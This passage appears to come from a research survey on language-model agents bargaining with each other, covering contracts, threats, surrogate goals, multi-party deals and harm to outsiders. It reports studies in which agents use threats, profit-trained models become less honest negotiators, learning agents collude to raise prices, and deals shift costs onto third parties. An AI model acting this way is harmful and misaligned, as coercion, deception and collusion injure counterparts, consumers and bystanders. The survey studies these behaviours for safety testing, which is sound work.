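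In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after the better-scoring models have spread through the population.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 23% | not available |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 32% | not available |
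| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Public mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation by the same standard of stability, so the gaps reflect how the models responded to them. Giving the models more information about others' histories lowered cooperation.

Contracts solved most of the trust problem, but payoffs still varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With contracts and an equal mix of models, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

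In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) also let models write their own contracts, this time in a game that combines trading with moving across a board. Some contracts compiled to code, and others were in ordinary language that needed interpreting later. The contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

Threats have worked less reliably. In a scheduling negotiation in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents that made threats often won their preferred slot, but the talks also often ended with no meeting scheduled. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini most often treated unpredictability as a strategy, which made it seem untrustworthy and worked less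 well than Claude's approach. Models can evidently reason about commitment, so a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will stay out of a commitment race just because nobody told it about such races.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran 3,604 simulated games in which the strongest member of a military alliance pressured a weaker one over territory. Coercive framing led to more escalation in all eight models. A test involving threats should therefore present the same payoffs in neutral and hostile language.

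*Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies what bargaining agents know about each other's payoffs by changing the rules for disclosing values and costs. The agents, which include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, never see each other's private reasoning.

| Experiment | What an agent could see about the other | Did they have to settle a split? |
|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Its full program | No |
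| *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | A similarity score | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The mediator's plan or the contract, but not its policy | Partly, through the vote on proposals |
| Wyse and colleagues | The contract | Yes |
| *Who Should Know What?* | Its values or costs, under some rules | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | Its messages and actions | Yes |
| Sarker and colleagues | Its votes and stated reasons | Yes |

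None of these experiments combines readable policies with a real dispute over the split, although these agents have to handle that situation. A test that combines them wouldn't be hard to build. Models, some told to follow the Nash rule and others the egalitarian rule, could write programs for the data centre and read each other's code before submitting a final version. The test would show whether they invent something like Armstrong's rule, race to commit or end up with nothing.

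### Testing surrogate goals and later improvements

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can treat a harmless threat like a real one. In one of its 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model should give in equally often in both versions.

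Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model uses separate requests to check whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and make a decision based on the translation. The third request doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't reason that the threat is harmless and ignore it.

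The researchers also checked for side effects using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. An agent that cares about burning money outside negotiations could waste its owner's resources trying to prevent it, so the three-step method looks better overall.

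In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, at the same rate as to real ones. A test that includes only real threats would miss this. Small samples can also make an agent seem to treat the two kinds of threat differently when it doesn't. If an agent gives in to each kind exactly half the time, then with 20 trials of each, the squared difference between the observed rates averages 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues subtract the part of the squared difference that comes from sampling noise.

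The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others from the same period. The threats were fixed text, so nobody tested whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for a different failure, in which a model endorses a commitment or a line of reasoning that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. For instance, a tester could ask a model to write bargaining instructions for a successor, then check whether the model tells the successor to carry out every threat in full without considering a harmless substitute. The Center wants to learn when current models make such mistakes and share examples with safety teams at AI companies. It limits the tests to clear mistakes in reasoning because attempts to change a model's bargaining behaviour more broadly could backfire.

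The Center has doubts about how much these tests will reveal, because clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and results from current models may not carry over to later ones. In the Center's informal experience so far, models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even with plenty of background material. The Center plans to collect scenarios in which an early decision makes an improvement impossible, and hopes to turn them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems.

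### Why more parties make agreement harder

If a deal needs everyone's consent, small chances of refusal add up. When each party independently accepts a proposal 90% of the time, a proposer succeeds 66% of the time with four counterparts and 14% of the time with nineteen. The parties can try again, but each can also hold out for more, since the deal can't go ahead without that party's consent.

Graded refusal also needs adjusting for groups. Suppose companies A, B and C are dividing 90 hours of computing time and a fair split is 30 each, but C demands 42 and offers A and B 24 each. To make this demand unprofitable, the deal should go through with probability just under 30/42, or 71%. If A and B each apply that probability separately, both accept only 51% of the time, and A averages 12 hours instead of 17. With ten companies and a demand that is also 40% above the fair share, the nine others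 would all accept only about 5% of the time. The companies responding to the demand can avoid these extra refusals by using one shared random draw.

Majority voting removes the veto, but whatever the split, two companies can always do better by agreeing on a different one. If any two of the three companies can impose a split, A and B can take 45 hours each. C can then offer A 50 and keep 40, and B can respond by offering A more than 50. The agents may therefore need to set the order of proposals, or a deadline, before they start.

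Refusing threats also becomes a collective problem. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* uses a model in which cooperation holds only if enough members enforce the alliance's rules. Each member would rather leave the burden of enforcement to the others, and if too few take it on, defection spreads.

Sarker and colleagues found that groups of language models can fail to agree even when an acceptable deal exists. In their games, five parties negotiated over projects with five issues and four options for each, which allowed 1,024 deals. A deal needed four votes, but one party secretly wanted the talks to fail, so in practice all four honest parties had to accept. Every game contained a deal that met all four parties' minimums. When two of the four were hard bargainers, groups running Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 47% of games and groups running Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%.

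Of the proposals that met their minimum, the hard bargainers rejected 72% in the Gemini groups and 81% in the Grok groups. Some honest parties also voted against acceptable deals because they assumed the saboteur's refusal had already blocked them, although the deals could have passed without the saboteur's vote.

The researchers then had the parties score each other's trustworthiness after every game. Most could pick out the saboteur within five games, but this didn't reliably produce more agreements. Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 points when the prompt also explained how to use the scores.

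Since every group contained a saboteur, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of group size alone. Other models also did far better in the same games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement 94.5% of the time, and almost none of its agreements left a party below its minimum.

### Owners who choose tougher agents

Owners can gain by choosing an agent that is harder to please than they are. Suppose A and B can divide $14 in any way and use the Nash rule, which gives them $7 each. A's owner trains A to dislike signing deals as much as it dislikes losing $4. The rule maximises (x − 4)(14 − x), where x is the money A receives, so A gets $9 and B gets $5. The owner doesn't share A's dislike and keeps the whole $9.

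If the two agents' reluctance is worth r_A and r_B, A's owner receives

(14 + r_A − r_B) / 2,

provided that r_A + r_B is at most 14. Each owner therefore gains by making their own agent a little more reluctant, whatever the other does. If both choose 4, they are back to $7 each. If both choose 8, no deal satisfies both agents, and both owners get nothing.

When r_A + r_B is exactly 14, A's owner receives r_A, so choosing an agent amounts to making a demand. Readable code doesn't solve this, because the agent's reluctance is real and the code accurately shows it. As with threats, the counterpart has to ask why the owner trained the agent this way, and treat reluctance meant to win concessions as hardball bargaining.

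Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, analyse the choice of agent as a game in its own right. In their example, two owners each choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one to negotiate a contract. Owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient and improves owner 2's bargaining position. The payoffs include the cost of the models, and owner 1's payoff is listed first.

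| | Owner 1: strong | Owner 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Owner 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Owner 2: strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Owner 2: cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Owner 1 does best with the cheap model, and owner 2 with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other does. They each get 3.90, though both would have done better with strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and the payoffs become 4.62 for owner 1 and 3.85 for owner 2. The total rises, but owner 2 loses 0.05 and so has a reason to oppose the ban. These payoffs come from assumed formulas, not from running real agents.

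Training for profit can have a similar effect. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training a model to earn more from bargaining made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. When the buyer and seller trained together, the seller came out ahead instead of the two settling on a middle price, and they earned less in total than untrained models did.

Sarker and colleagues note that firms already use language models in contract discussions and automated negotiations with suppliers. These firms need to know which of their choices affect the result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is a useful template for testing this because it separates the effects of the model's capability, the company that supplies the model and the wording of the prompt. Its main tests cover nine models and 2,160 supply-chain negotiations.

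### When one model sets the standard

If many owners use the same model, its fairness standard can become the one everyone else has to follow. Suppose that agents in the data centre accept only their own fair point, and that a share m of the agents in each role use the Nash standard while the rest use the egalitarian one. A's owner expects 8m from the Nash standard and 6.4(1 − m) from the egalitarian one, so Nash is better if m is above 44%. For B's owner, the corresponding amounts are 6m and 6.4(1 − m), so the threshold is 52%.

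Once a model that follows the Nash rule has more than 52% of the market, every new owner does best to adopt its standard. That includes the owners of B-type agents, who would all be better off if everyone used the egalitarian rule. Owners have less reason to adopt it if agents compromise when their standards differ, since a mismatch then does less harm.

The competition in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* creates the same pressure. It ranks each result against the payoffs that other players got in the same role. Most of those players settle near even splits, so an entry that demanded its full equilibrium share would rank lower. The rule-based agent therefore uses equilibrium reasoning to decide which offers to accept, but adjusts its demands to what the other players usually do.

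A shared fairness standard prevents clashes, but it can also make an agent look better in testing than it is. Copies of a model tend to agree because they reason in similar ways. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a pricing experiment in which four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved identically until randomness was added to their choices. Tests should therefore include models from other providers and agents with a different fairness standard. Copies of a widely used model also share its weaknesses, so a greedy demand that works on one will probably work on all of them.

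### Harm to people outside the deal

So far, a good result has meant one that is good for the bargaining agents, but the commitments that let them cooperate can hurt everyone else. Two sellers that could undercut each other are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they cooperate by both keeping their prices high. FairBot would sustain this agreement as readily as any other. Even without readable code, learning agents raise prices when they keep the same partners, according to *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*.

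An agreement can also shift costs onto someone outside the negotiation. Suppose the shared schedule earns A and B $14 but delays a third customer's jobs, which costs that customer $5, while another schedule earns A and B $12 and delays nobody. The agents will choose the first schedule, although it produces $9 overall and the second produces $12. The first schedule is on the Pareto frontier only because that frontier leaves out the third customer.

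Failed bargains can do the same kind of damage. If B carries out its threat to flood the network, every customer's jobs may slow down. A surrogate threat could avoid this, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that replacing the original threat is harder when it would have drawn in a third player. For example, that player might have pressed A to give in. A harmless threat would remove that pressure, so A might not respond as it would have to the real one.

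Testers can record these effects by giving outsiders their own column of payoffs and comparing it with what outsiders would get if the agents never negotiated. Before the agents start to bargain, the data centre's operator, who has to answer to all its customers, could reject arrangements that leave outsiders worse off.
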